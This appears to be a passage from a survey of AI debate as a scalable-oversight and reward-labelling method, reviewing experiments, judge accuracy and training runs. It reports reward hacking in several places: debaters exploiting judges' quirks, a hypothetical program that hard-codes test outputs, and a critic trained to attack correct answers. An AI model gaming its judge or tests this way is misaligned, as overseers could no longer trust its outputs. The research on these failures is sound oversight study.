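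Some of these signs are easy to hide. Hackenburg and colleagues delayed the limited models' replies by about the time a debater takes to write, and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person. A trainer could also show the judge both speeches at once, as the New York University team did. Style is harder to disguise, as the transcription errors in Zhang and colleagues' debates showed.

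### The effect of unequal opponents

Reinforcement learning also works badly when one side nearly always wins. Suppose the machine receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and wins with probability *p*. Its average reward is *p*. The variance, which measures how much the rewards differ from that average, is:

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variance of the reward, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.25 when the machine's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.5, but only 0.0475 when *p* is 0.95. The difference matters because the model learns from *r* − *b*, the gap between its reward and the baseline. If the machine wins 95% of its debates and the baseline is its average reward, a win gives a gap of +0.05 and a loss gives −0.95, so the model gets most of its information from one debate in twenty.

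Many trainers now compute the baseline from a group of attempts at the same question, as in *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). If the machine argues a question in eight independent debates and wins or loses them all, every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from the group. If its chance of winning each debate is *p*, this happens with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

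The table below includes some real win rates. The debater trained by Arnesen and colleagues won 67% of its debates against the average debater in their sample, and 82.5% against the imitation-trained model it started from. Those opponents were machines, but the same arithmetic applies to human opponents.

| Win rate *p* | Example | Variance | All eight debates end the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
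| 50% | Equal opponents | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 67% | Arnesen and colleagues, average opponent | 0.22 | 4% |
| 82.5% | Arnesen and colleagues, starting model | 0.14 | 21% |
| 85% | DeepDebater, human-written cases | 0.13 | 27% |
| 95% | A very unequal match | 0.0475 | 66% |

A moderate advantage for the machine does little harm. But if the machine won 95% of the time, a trainer who ran eight debates on each of 100 questions would learn nothing from about 530 of the 800 debates, even though a person would have had to argue in each one.

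An average win rate can hide some of this waste. Suppose the machine wins half the time on half of the questions and always wins on the rest. About half of the groups are then useless, because the machine never loses on the easy questions. Its average win rate is 75%, but if it won 75% of the time on every question, only 10% of the groups would be useless.

Graded verdicts help a little, because a judge who gives the machine 0.93 in one debate and 0.97 in another has at least indicated which went better. But a gap that small may only reflect the judge's inconsistency. GRPO usually divides each gap by the spread of rewards within the group, which can turn tiny differences into full-sized updates.

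Unequal skill also makes the verdict a poor label for the correct answer, because the verdict mostly reflects which debater is better. Suppose the machine defends the correct answer in half its debates, and wins 97% of those and 93% of the others. When it wins, the chance that its answer is correct is 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.93), or about 51%. If the debaters were instead equally skilled, and whoever had the correct answer won 70% of the time, the winner's answer would be correct 70% of the time.

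Irving and colleagues relied on self-play to keep the two sides even. A human opponent doesn't improve every time the model does, and neither does a fixed model, such as the critic that Kenton and colleagues left out of training in one experiment. A trainer could make the sides more even by limiting the machine, since Hackenburg and colleagues' caps on length and speed brought models level with coached debaters. The limits would need to get stricter as the model improved, and at some point the model would be practising a kind of argument quite unlike the one its developers want.

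## Untrained machine debates as a source of reward labels

Debates between two copies of one model avoid the cost and the unequal skill of human opponents. Before training, a developer can test whether the verdicts would make good rewards by having existing models debate questions with known answers and counting how often the judge is right. Most experiments on machine debate have been tests like this. Their main weakness is that the debaters have not yet been rewarded for fooling the judge, so the verdicts may be more accurate than they would be during training.

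### Hidden stories and visible problems

Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported the best-known early test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Models that had read a QuALITY story argued for opposite answers before a judge who hadn't read it. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help.

Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive without training them, using a method called *best-of-N*. The debater writes N versions of a speech, a judge model scores them, and the highest-scoring version goes into the debate. Michael recounts in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that as the debaters got better at winning, judge accuracy rose in debate but fell in consultancy. Training also makes debaters better at winning, so a trainer wants judge accuracy to rise as they improve. But *Inference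 only debate experiments using math problems* describes a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan, also with hidden stories, in which judge accuracy didn't improve.

Kenton and colleagues extended these tests in 2024 to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, using judge models weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. For a trainer, the more important comparison is with a judge who answers alone, since that takes much less compute. Debate beat the lone judge on tasks where only the debaters could see the text, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters raised judge accuracy, though by less than in earlier studies.

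The gains probably shrank because the debaters no longer had evidence to quote that the judge hadn't seen. With a maths problem, the judge already has all the information and often an answer in mind, so a debate helps only if it reveals a mistake the judge would have missed. It can also talk the judge out of a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic, partly because their experiments provided no direct evidence about debate as a training method.

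The format of the debates may matter too. OpenAI's team abandoned free-form debate in 2019 because liars kept evading questions. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) returned to that format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

People judging visible claims have been somewhat more accurate with machine debate than with consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants' accuracy on statements about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. If the debate verdicts had been used as reward labels, about three in ten would still have been wrong. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable. A trainer could therefore keep only the confident verdicts, but would probably lose many of the hardest questions.

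### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues directly studied verdicts as reward labels in May 2026. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another in a few example pairs, then applies it to a new grid. A program can check every answer to both kinds of problem.

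A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether to agree or disagree with it. Both then made two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and solution.

In the comparison condition, *open consultancy*, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. The researchers also tried shorter versions of both methods. In the shorter consultancy, the judge saw only the problem and the solution, much as in ordinary RLAIF. In the shorter debate, the judge also saw the critic's opening speech.

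Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because plain accuracy can make a useless judge look good. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60%, though it has told the trainer nothing. For each class of solutions, correct and incorrect, F1 is:

F1 = 2*h* ÷ (2*h* + *w* + *m*)

For the correct class, *h* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *w* the number of incorrect solutions it accepts, and *m* the number of correct solutions it rejects. The judge that accepts everything has *h* = 60, *w* = 40 and *m* = 0, which gives an F1 of 0.75. For the incorrect class, *h* is the number of incorrect solutions the judge rejects. This judge rejects none, so its F1 for that class is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, here 0.375. A judge that accepts 50 of the 60 correct solutions and rejects 25 of the 40 incorrect ones gets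 F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.67, for a macro-F1 of 0.73.

The percentages below show how many problems each model solved on its own. The other columns give the judge's macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%), Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%), Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | ARC | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
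| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%), Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | ARC | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%), gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%), Qwen3-4B (52%) | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1) for the first three pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge did better in consultancy than before when given a simpler prompt, and the advantage of debate fell from 14 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable, so they put the overall range at 7 to 16 points.

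The first three judges also scored 15 to 19 points higher with debate than when they saw only the solution. This is good evidence that a critic can improve a label even when nothing is hidden from the judge.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. For the three pairs where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who wants only one label per solution can therefore stop after the critic's first speech. Elasky and colleagues don't extend this finding to training, where models might still learn from the rebuttals.

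The team later added olympiad-style mathematics, and those results show why the choice of baseline matters. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 with the solution alone. Debate beat consultancy only because the one-sided defence lowered the judge's score. For the smaller Qwen pair, the score was 0.575 with debate and 0.625 with the solution alone, so a trainer would have got better labels by skipping the debate.

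### What separates the judges who benefit

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

To test the skill condition, they compared the macro-F1 of the critic's own agree-or-disagree decisions with that of a judge who had seen only the solution. For the two pairs where debate failed, the critic had almost no advantage, scoring 0.7 points above the Qwen3-4B judge and slightly below the gpt-oss judge. A more obvious measure, whether the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, didn't predict the results because this was true of all five pairs. Being better at checking doesn't help a judge who can already check solutions as well as the debater.

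For the condition about checking, the researchers reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see whether each correct verdict included the judge's own derivation. The three judges that benefited from debate included one in at least 91% of the full debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge included one in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. These judges seemed to take the critic's objection as evidence and stop working out the answer themselves.

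Five pairs are too few to establish either condition. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the results don't show which one matters more, or whether both simply reflect how capable the models are. The critic and the judge also came from the same model family in every pair, so they might miss the same errors. A critic from another family could raise objections that the judge would not produce on its own.

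Another problem is that, in the successful cases, judges who had read the critic ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. They may have checked its claims, but they were hardly more accurate than the critic alone, and the team has since acknowledged that the judges may mostly be approving what the critic says without checking it. If so, a trainer could get nearly the same labels by asking the critic. The reason to have a judge is that the critic might be dishonest, and this critic was not rewarded for dishonesty.

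### Two kinds of wrong label

For the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of right ones. The critic could give the judge something definite to check, such as an input on which the program fails. One-sided defences had mostly made judges more willing to accept solutions.

Elasky and colleagues consider it better to reduce how often wrong answers are rewarded than how often right answers are rejected. They argue that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. However, when the baseline is 0.5, a right answer that receives 0 becomes less likely, so the model also learns something false from that error.

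On average, rejecting right answers does as much harm as accepting wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and an answer gets a reward of 1 if accepted and 0 if not. Right answers then get an average reward of *t* and wrong answers get *f*, so the advantage of being right is *t* − *f*. Lowering *t* by ten percentage points reduces this advantage as much as raising *f* by ten points.

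The difference appears when the model can search for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of ordinary right answers and 20% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts one unusual kind of wrong answer, such as a program that recognises the test examples in the question and prints the expected results. Even if only 1% of the model's answers are like this at first, they always receive a reward of 1, while right answers receive an average reward of 0.8, so training makes them more common until the model produces little else.

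If the judge always rejects one unusual kind of right answer, the model stops giving that kind and still earns 0.8 from the ordinary right answers. The trainer loses something only on questions where the unusual answer is the only right one.

This also limits what we can learn from macro-F1 before training. A kind of error that appears in 1% of the answers barely changes the score, yet it can determine what the model learns. A high score on untrained debates is therefore a reason to try training with the judge, but it gives little assurance that the training will work.

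The answer a benchmark treats as correct is sometimes wrong. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, and the arguments revealed cases where the official tests didn't match the written task. They used these cases to build a corrected version of the benchmark.

### A critic or a grader?

A researcher with experience of earlier debate studies objected online that this set-up no longer sounded like adversarial debate. To the researcher, a critic who reasons privately, decides whether the solution is right and then shares that reasoning with everyone looked more like a "scaffolded grader", a model that marks an answer using some extra steps. The researcher thought the adversarial case was the one that mattered for supervising models stronger than their judges.

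The team agreed that its debates weren't adversarial. It had let the critic agree because it wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy, and it planned to train models in both kinds of game. In its proposed version, the debaters would compete for reward when they disagree. When they agree, neither would receive anything, unless both are wrong, in which case both would lose.

That answers the worry about fairness but not the larger objection. A critic forced to attack a correct solution has to invent a flaw, so its stance provides no information. Letting the critic agree makes its stance very informative, but only if the critic is honest, and debate is supposed to work without assuming honesty. The proposed rewards also have problems. A proposer would earn nothing for a right answer that the critic endorses, and the trainer would have to know when both debaters are wrong. On questions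 without an answer key, the trainer could learn this only from the judge's verdict.

The same researcher also suspected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers. The effect was small. For the larger Qwen pair on code, judges who guessed at random but accepted as many solutions as the real judges did would score 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy, a difference of about one of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose with debate, by 7.6 points for that pair and almost 11 for each of the two ARC pairs.

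### Best-of-N as a stand-in for self-play

Counting correct verdicts can't show which answers a model would learn to give. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, tried to estimate what a model would learn without changing any weights. Its method applies best-of-N to both the proposer and the critic, then measures how often the chosen solutions have correct answers.

For each question, the proposer writes 50 solutions and the critic writes 50 critiques of each. The judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability the judge model gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers first make the critic favour the critiques that lower a solution's score most. They then work out what each solution would score against that critic, and make the proposer favour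 the solutions with the highest scores.

An example with two solutions and two critiques of each shows why the order matters. Suppose solution A scores 0.9 after one critique and 0.2 after the other, while solution B scores 0.6 and 0.5. Both average 0.55 if the critic picks at random. But a critic who always picks the more damaging critique leaves A with 0.2 and B with 0.5, so the proposer should choose B.

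The researchers can increase the pressure on either side gradually. If they rank the N solutions from worst to best and the proposer keeps the best of *n* random draws, with repeats allowed, it chooses the solution in place *k* with probability:

(*k* ÷ N)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being drawn in a single draw and about an 18% chance in ten draws. The same formula works for the critic with the ranking reversed, so one set of samples covers every combination of a weak or strong proposer with a weak or strong critic.

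The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an easier set of grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them). Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet got right in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts. Unlike the critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, this critic was instructed never to concede.

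With no critic, pressure on the proposer had opposite effects on different tasks. On ARC, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised answer accuracy by about 20 points. On LiveCodeBench, the judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct, which is reward hacking that appeared without any training.

Adding a critic removed the problem on LiveCodeBench and reduced it on the Lean proofs. Letting the proposer reply raised answer accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC but lowered it on Lean. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals didn't change their judges' accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment's critic had to attack every solution, which gave proposers with correct solutions more criticism to answer.

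More text alone doesn't explain the improvement on the first two tasks. When the researchers gave the proposer extra thinking time equal in length to the longest debate, it still did worse on those tasks than with a critic and a rebuttal. On Lean, the extra thinking time helped more than the debate.

Strengthening the critic by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques barely changed answer accuracy, and the difference was within the margin of error. If this holds up, a developer could train a proposer against a fixed critic and save the compute needed for self-play. However, Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive because estimates based on only the strongest critiques are noisy. The proposer may also not have been under enough pressure to find weaknesses in the ordinary critic.

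Individual questions suggest that a stronger critic helps when it can find a counterexample. One LiveCodeBench problem asks how many random steps, on average, it takes to visit every point of a network. The proposer guessed a formula that happened to fit the sample. An ordinary critic tried some small cases and concluded that the formula matched them all, and the proposer scored 0.59. When a stronger critic considered a central point with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and said the true answer was 4, the proposer's score fell to zero.

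The verdict was right because the formula is wrong, but the critique's answer is also wrong. The walk reaches one neighbour in the first step. From there, it has a one in two chance of reaching the other every two steps, which takes four more steps on average, so the true answer is 5. A judge who rewards a confident number without checking it will label this solution correctly, but will mislabel a correct solution whenever a critic miscalculates its output.

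In a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's score over them. Picking the most damaging critique made little difference, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. Someone who only wants labels may therefore spend money better by averaging over several independent critiques than by searching for the most damaging one.

The full procedure, with 20 rebuttals to every critique, needs about 52,500 speeches per question, which cost roughly $500 to generate with Sonnet and $3 to judge. To save money, the researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics then reasoned in their speeches, where the judge could see it. They sometimes claimed several flaws and withdrew the claims before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt them.

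Best-of-N also differs from training in two ways that have opposite effects on how much a debater can exploit the judge. A commenter on the 2024 work by Kenton and colleagues pointed out that picking the speech the judge likes best is a little like giving the debater a perfect model of the judge. A debater in training has to learn the judge's preferences from past verdicts and will get some of them wrong. Best-of-N may therefore exploit the judge more thoroughly on any single question than a trained debater could. But it starts afresh on each question, while a model in training can discover a trick that works on all of them. Critics in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues found such a trick when they learned to write at length.

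## From human transcripts to self-play at New York University

In 2024 Arnesen and colleagues reported the first training run in which better debaters made their judge more accurate. They trained one model to imitate the speeches from human debates and another on the verdicts, then had the first model debate itself. The debater was a small Llama 3 model and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, both very weak by the standards of late 2026. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how a trainer can use data from two pairings in one pipeline, and its comparisons with consultancy help explain what debate training does.

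### An earlier attempt at Anthropic

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2 on QuALITY questions about stories the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other's. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had used several rounds, but the models lost coherence and didn't engage with their opponents.

Each side's reward was the logarithm of the odds the judge gave it. If the judge gave side A a probability of 0.75, A received log(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.1, and B received −1.1. One model wrote both speeches and learned from both rewards.

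At first Radhakrishnan trained only the debater, which learned a formula that the judge favoured. When it had to defend the wrong answer, it began by conceding that the other answer might look correct "at first glance", then said that a closer look supported its own. Radhakrishnan solved the problem by training the judge at the same time as the debater, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. The table compares the judge's accuracy on 500 other questions with that of a judge that had the same training but saw no speeches.

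| Training step | Judge with speeches | Judge without speeches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure averages over debaters of different strengths, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% comes from training the judge. When Radhakrishnan kept the judge the same and compared weaker debaters with stronger ones, accuracy showed no clear trend, although the stronger debaters won more. Accuracy fell considerably when one debater was much stronger than the other.

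Radhakrishnan suspected that the models weren't capable enough. The lack of replies probably wasn't the main reason, because the New York University team later found a positive trend in debates with only one speech per side. The effect may also have been too small to detect, since with 500 questions chance typically moves an accuracy figure by about two points, and the later gain was only four.

Training the judge in this design also requires an answer key, which a developer won't have for the questions debate is meant for. Radhakrishnan planned to train the judge on tasks with known answers, then freeze it while the debaters learned a new task.

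### A judge that imitates people

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts instead of an answer key. They didn't want to use GPT-4-Turbo as it was, because its stated probabilities were overconfident and it sided with an untrained consultant 72% of the time. Consultants were right only half the time, so such a judge must accept a wrong answer in at least 22% of cases.

The training data consisted of 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the New York University experiments and from Khan and colleagues. Each came with a person's choice of winner and their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. After training, the judge was more accurate and much better *calibrated*, meaning that when it gave a probability of 80%, it was correct about 80% of the time.

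Calibration matters here because the judge's probability is the reward. If the judge gives every winner 99%, two winning speeches earn the same reward even when one is better.

### Learning to debate by imitation

The Llama model first learned to debate from the 564 human speeches and 2,010 speeches by GPT-4-Turbo, each the best of 32 attempts. Human speeches made up only 22% of the debate data. The researchers mixed in 1,716 examples of ordinary instructions and answers so that the model would still follow instructions.

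They also had to start from a version of Llama 3 that could read much longer texts, because the standard model could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the stories were over 10,000 tokens long.

The model learned the basic form of a debate speech through imitation, but that didn't make it a strong debater. In a tournament against versions from later in training, the imitation-trained model had an estimated 31% chance of beating an average opponent.

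### One debate as a tree

The preference pairs for the next stage came from branching debates between two copies of the model. One side, the target, wrote two versions of each of its two speeches, while its opponent wrote one speech at each point.

One of their questions asks why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling. Debater A says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and Debater B says they want to make money. Suppose A is the target. A's first opening quotes a character's plan to build up a community, and its second makes the same claim without a quote. The judge's probabilities below are invented.

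```
A's opening           A's second speech      Judge's probability for A

Opening 1 (0.70) ---+--- Speech 1a ------------ 0.80
                    |
                    +--- Speech 1b ------------ 0.60

Opening 2 (0.40) ---+--- Speech 2a ------------ 0.42
                    |
                    +--- Speech 2b ------------ 0.38
```

A second speech's score is the judge's probability for the one debate that contains it. An opening's score is the average probability for the two debates that begin with it, so opening 1 gets (0.80 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.70 and opening 2 gets 0.40.

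The tree gives three preference pairs: opening 1 over opening 2, speech 1a over 1b, and speech 2a over 2b. Speeches 1a and 2a can't form a pair, because they follow different openings.

B writes a new second speech for each opening, so an opening that invites a damaging reply should get a lower score. The method could therefore teach a debater to avoid claims that an opponent can refute. But the scores are noisy because each opening is judged on only two endings, and a good opening could lose its pairwise comparison just because a poor second speech followed it.

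### The loss, term by term

The researchers trained the model on these pairs with a modified form of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a model towards producing the better speech in each pair. Their version also uses how much better that speech was, which ordinary DPO does not use. They chose it over the usual reinforcement learning methods because it was easier to set up and tune.

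Call the two speeches y₁ and y₂, their scores r₁ and r₂, and the text the debater had read before writing them x. The scores first become a target, which is how strongly the model should prefer y₁:

P = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂))

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. The constant γ sets how strongly a gap in scores affects this probability, and the researchers used γ = 7 for debate.

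The model's current preference is:

Q = σ(β[log(π(y₁ | x) ÷ π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) ÷ π₀(y₂ | x))])

π is the probability that the model being trained produces a speech, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed copy from before this stage produces it. At the start the two are equal, so both logarithms are zero and Q is 50% for every pair. Q rises above 50% when training has made y₁ more likely relative to y₂ than it was in the fixed copy. The constant β, here 0.5, limits how far the model moves, since a larger β lets a smaller change reach the target.

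Training lowers the following loss:

L = −P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q) − α log π(y* | x)

The first two terms are the *cross-entropy* between P and Q, which is smallest when Q equals P. The last term raises the probability of the better speech, y*. Without it, training could widen the gap between the two speeches' probabilities while lowering both. Its weight α is only 0.005. Arnesen and colleagues print this term as +απ(y*), which would lower the probability of y*, but they say the term is meant to raise it, so the formula above uses the standard form of an imitation loss.

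Setting Q equal to P gives the last column of the next table. The model should then favour the better speech over the worse one e^(γ(r₁ − r₂) ÷ β) times as much as it did at the start.

| Pair | Gap in scores | Target P | Change in relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 1 over opening 2 | 0.30 | 89% | 67 times |
| Speech 1a over 1b | 0.20 | 80% | 16 times |
| Speech 2a over 2b | 0.04 | 57% | 1.8 times |

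Over a speech of 300 tokens, a factor of 67 comes to only about 1.4% per token. Ordinary DPO would set the target at 100% for all three pairs, including the last, where the gap of 0.04 may well be noise.

Using the size of the gap helped. The researchers tried three rewards: the judge's probability, its logarithm, and the log-odds that Radhakrishnan had used. After one round of training, the logarithm and log-odds models beat a model trained with ordinary DPO in 67% and 71% of debates, respectively, but both narrowly lost to the one trained on the plain probability. Log-odds count a rise from 90% to 99% as slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%, so they heavily reward a debater for making a nearly certain judge even surer.

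### How much data it took

Each branching debate needed nine speeches and four verdicts. In each iteration, the researchers ran two such debates on each of 1,252 questions, with each side as the target once, which gave 7,512 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs and used the improved model to generate another 7,512. Then, starting again from the imitation-trained model, they trained it on all 15,024.

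The two iterations required about 20,000 verdicts, more than 12 times as many as the human verdicts used to train the judge. Reusing the first set of pairs saved compute, but those speeches were less on-policy by then.

### What improved

Arnesen and colleagues tested the debaters on 433 questions from stories that the human transcripts hadn't covered. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against the average version. When it debated a copy of itself, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often than when two copies of the imitation-trained model debated. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶), but it amounts to only about 17 of the 433 questions.

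The researchers trained a consultant in the same way. Its success rate rose from 36% to about 50%, yet the judge became no more accurate. The consultant must therefore have gained about as much when defending wrong answers as when defending right ones.

To find out why debate did better, the researchers added two stronger forms of consultancy. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads a case for each answer separately and the researchers average the two verdicts. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both cases together. The table below shows averages over all stages of training. "Easier" questions are the 66% that the imitation-trained debater answered correctly when it could choose a side.

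| Method | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points, and double consultancy, in which neither side answers the other, beat it by seven. Hearing a case for both answers added about four points, and reading the two cases side by side added another three. A trainer who only wanted labels for these answers could get most of the benefit from two one-sided speeches.

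### Why the opponent still mattered

Refutation can account for at most two points, and even those may come from differences in how the debaters and consultants were trained. The judge also did just as well when each side gave only one speech and could not reply to the other.

Either the replies were poor or the judge made little use of them. The debate about the family suggests that poor replies were at least part of the problem. Each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words, then says that the story never mentions the motive the other side proposes, a claim that no quotation can prove.

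The one-speech debates also give the best evidence that an opponent helps during training. At test time they are identical to double consultancy, since the judge reads one speech for each answer and neither writer has seen the other's. The only difference is whether the model was trained with an opponent or alone to persuade the judge. At the start of training, the judge was about equally accurate with both kinds of model. From halfway through training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant.

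An opponent can have this effect without addressing the other speech. A bare assertion may persuade a judge who reads nothing else, but it looks weak beside a speech full of quotations. The trained debater used 96% more quoted words than the imitation-trained one. The consultant used 70% fewer, though this figure varied so much that it was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of what it quoted repeated its first.

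The consultant also seems to have learned the quirks of one particular judge. When the researchers replaced that judge with an untrained GPT-4o, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

These results have the usual limit of hidden-story experiments, because the debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the text. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was otherwise far more capable than the debaters.

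The researchers also assigned the sides, so the debater didn't learn to choose correct answers. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael notes this gap in the whole line of work. He adds that researchers had done little work on how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that improves the model.

### What a judge learns from human verdicts

About 10% of the human verdicts in the judge model's training data were wrong. Random errors make the model a little less certain, but it still picks the right winners. If the errors follow a pattern, however, the model learns it. For example, if people tend to favour longer speeches, the model rewards padding.

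Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured errors of the second kind. They generated debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, length or emphasis on information the judge had seen early. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

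That average may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models. The study was also too small to show that any one of the four techniques worked on its own. But even a modest bias can matter in training. If a judge model inherited the full shift, two speeches that differed only in style could get scores 0.086 apart. With γ = 7, the loss above would then train the debater, across thousands of pairs, towards a 65% preference for the manipulative speech.

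Collecting more verdicts on each debate reduces random errors. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups of people, weighting each verdict by the person's confidence. The group verdicts were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for individual verdicts in their main debate experiment. Letting people discuss the debate first didn't improve accuracy further. But voting can't remove a bias that everyone shares, and it multiplies the cost of each label.

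Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) suggests changing the rules of debate instead. If Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it's false, Bob could overrule the human judge's answers on a small, fixed share of questions. With perfect play, Alice would then win only if her argument held up despite that many errors.

Deciding which questions to count is difficult. People might be wrong about very few everyday questions but about most of the strange ones that trained debaters would put to them. A learned judge has the same problem, because during training it is given speeches unlike any in its human data. A commenter asked how anyone could measure the share of errors without an answer key. Someone replied that teams of experts could spend much longer on some of the questions.

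In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues propose recording more about how people reach their verdicts. For every debate, a dataset would contain the speeches in order, the source of each piece of evidence, and the verdict with the judge's reasons and expertise. The proposal covers debates between people, between a person and a model, and between models. When a person debates a model, the record should include any word limit on the model, and the person must know that the opponent is a machine. When models debate each other, the record should include their names and instructions.

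Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on winners and confidence levels alone, so it had no direct way to learn whether a quotation or a confident tone had convinced a person. Written reasons would help only partly, since people often don't know what swayed them. The blueprint is a plan for collecting data, and nobody has yet shown that a judge trained on such records is harder to fool.

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used an existing model as the judge instead of training one on human verdicts. They also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning and measured whether the debater's own answers were correct.

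## Two training runs of 2026 where the incentives did not work as intended

Two other teams trained debaters by reinforcement learning in 2026. In one run, the critic learned to win by attacking correct answers. In the other, the debaters barely learned to play the debate game.

### A critic paid to object

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent with their own. Unlike the New York University team, Wells's team let the model generate its own answers so that they could measure whether training improved the answers. Two proposers often gave essentially the same solution, so the team used one proposer and one critic.

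The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, played both debaters. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in the first set of runs and the same Qwen model in the second. The team compared four ways of rewarding the proposer.

| Set-up | What determines the reward | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The judge reads only the proposal | Floor |
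| Two-turn debate | The judge reads the proposal and a critique | In between |
| Four-turn debate | The judge also reads the proposer's reply and the critic's last word | In between |
| RLVR | The known correct answer | Ceiling |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*RLVR*) is the ceiling because it rewards the proposer for exactly what the team was measuring. Consultancy is the floor because a weak judge makes many mistakes and nobody points them out.

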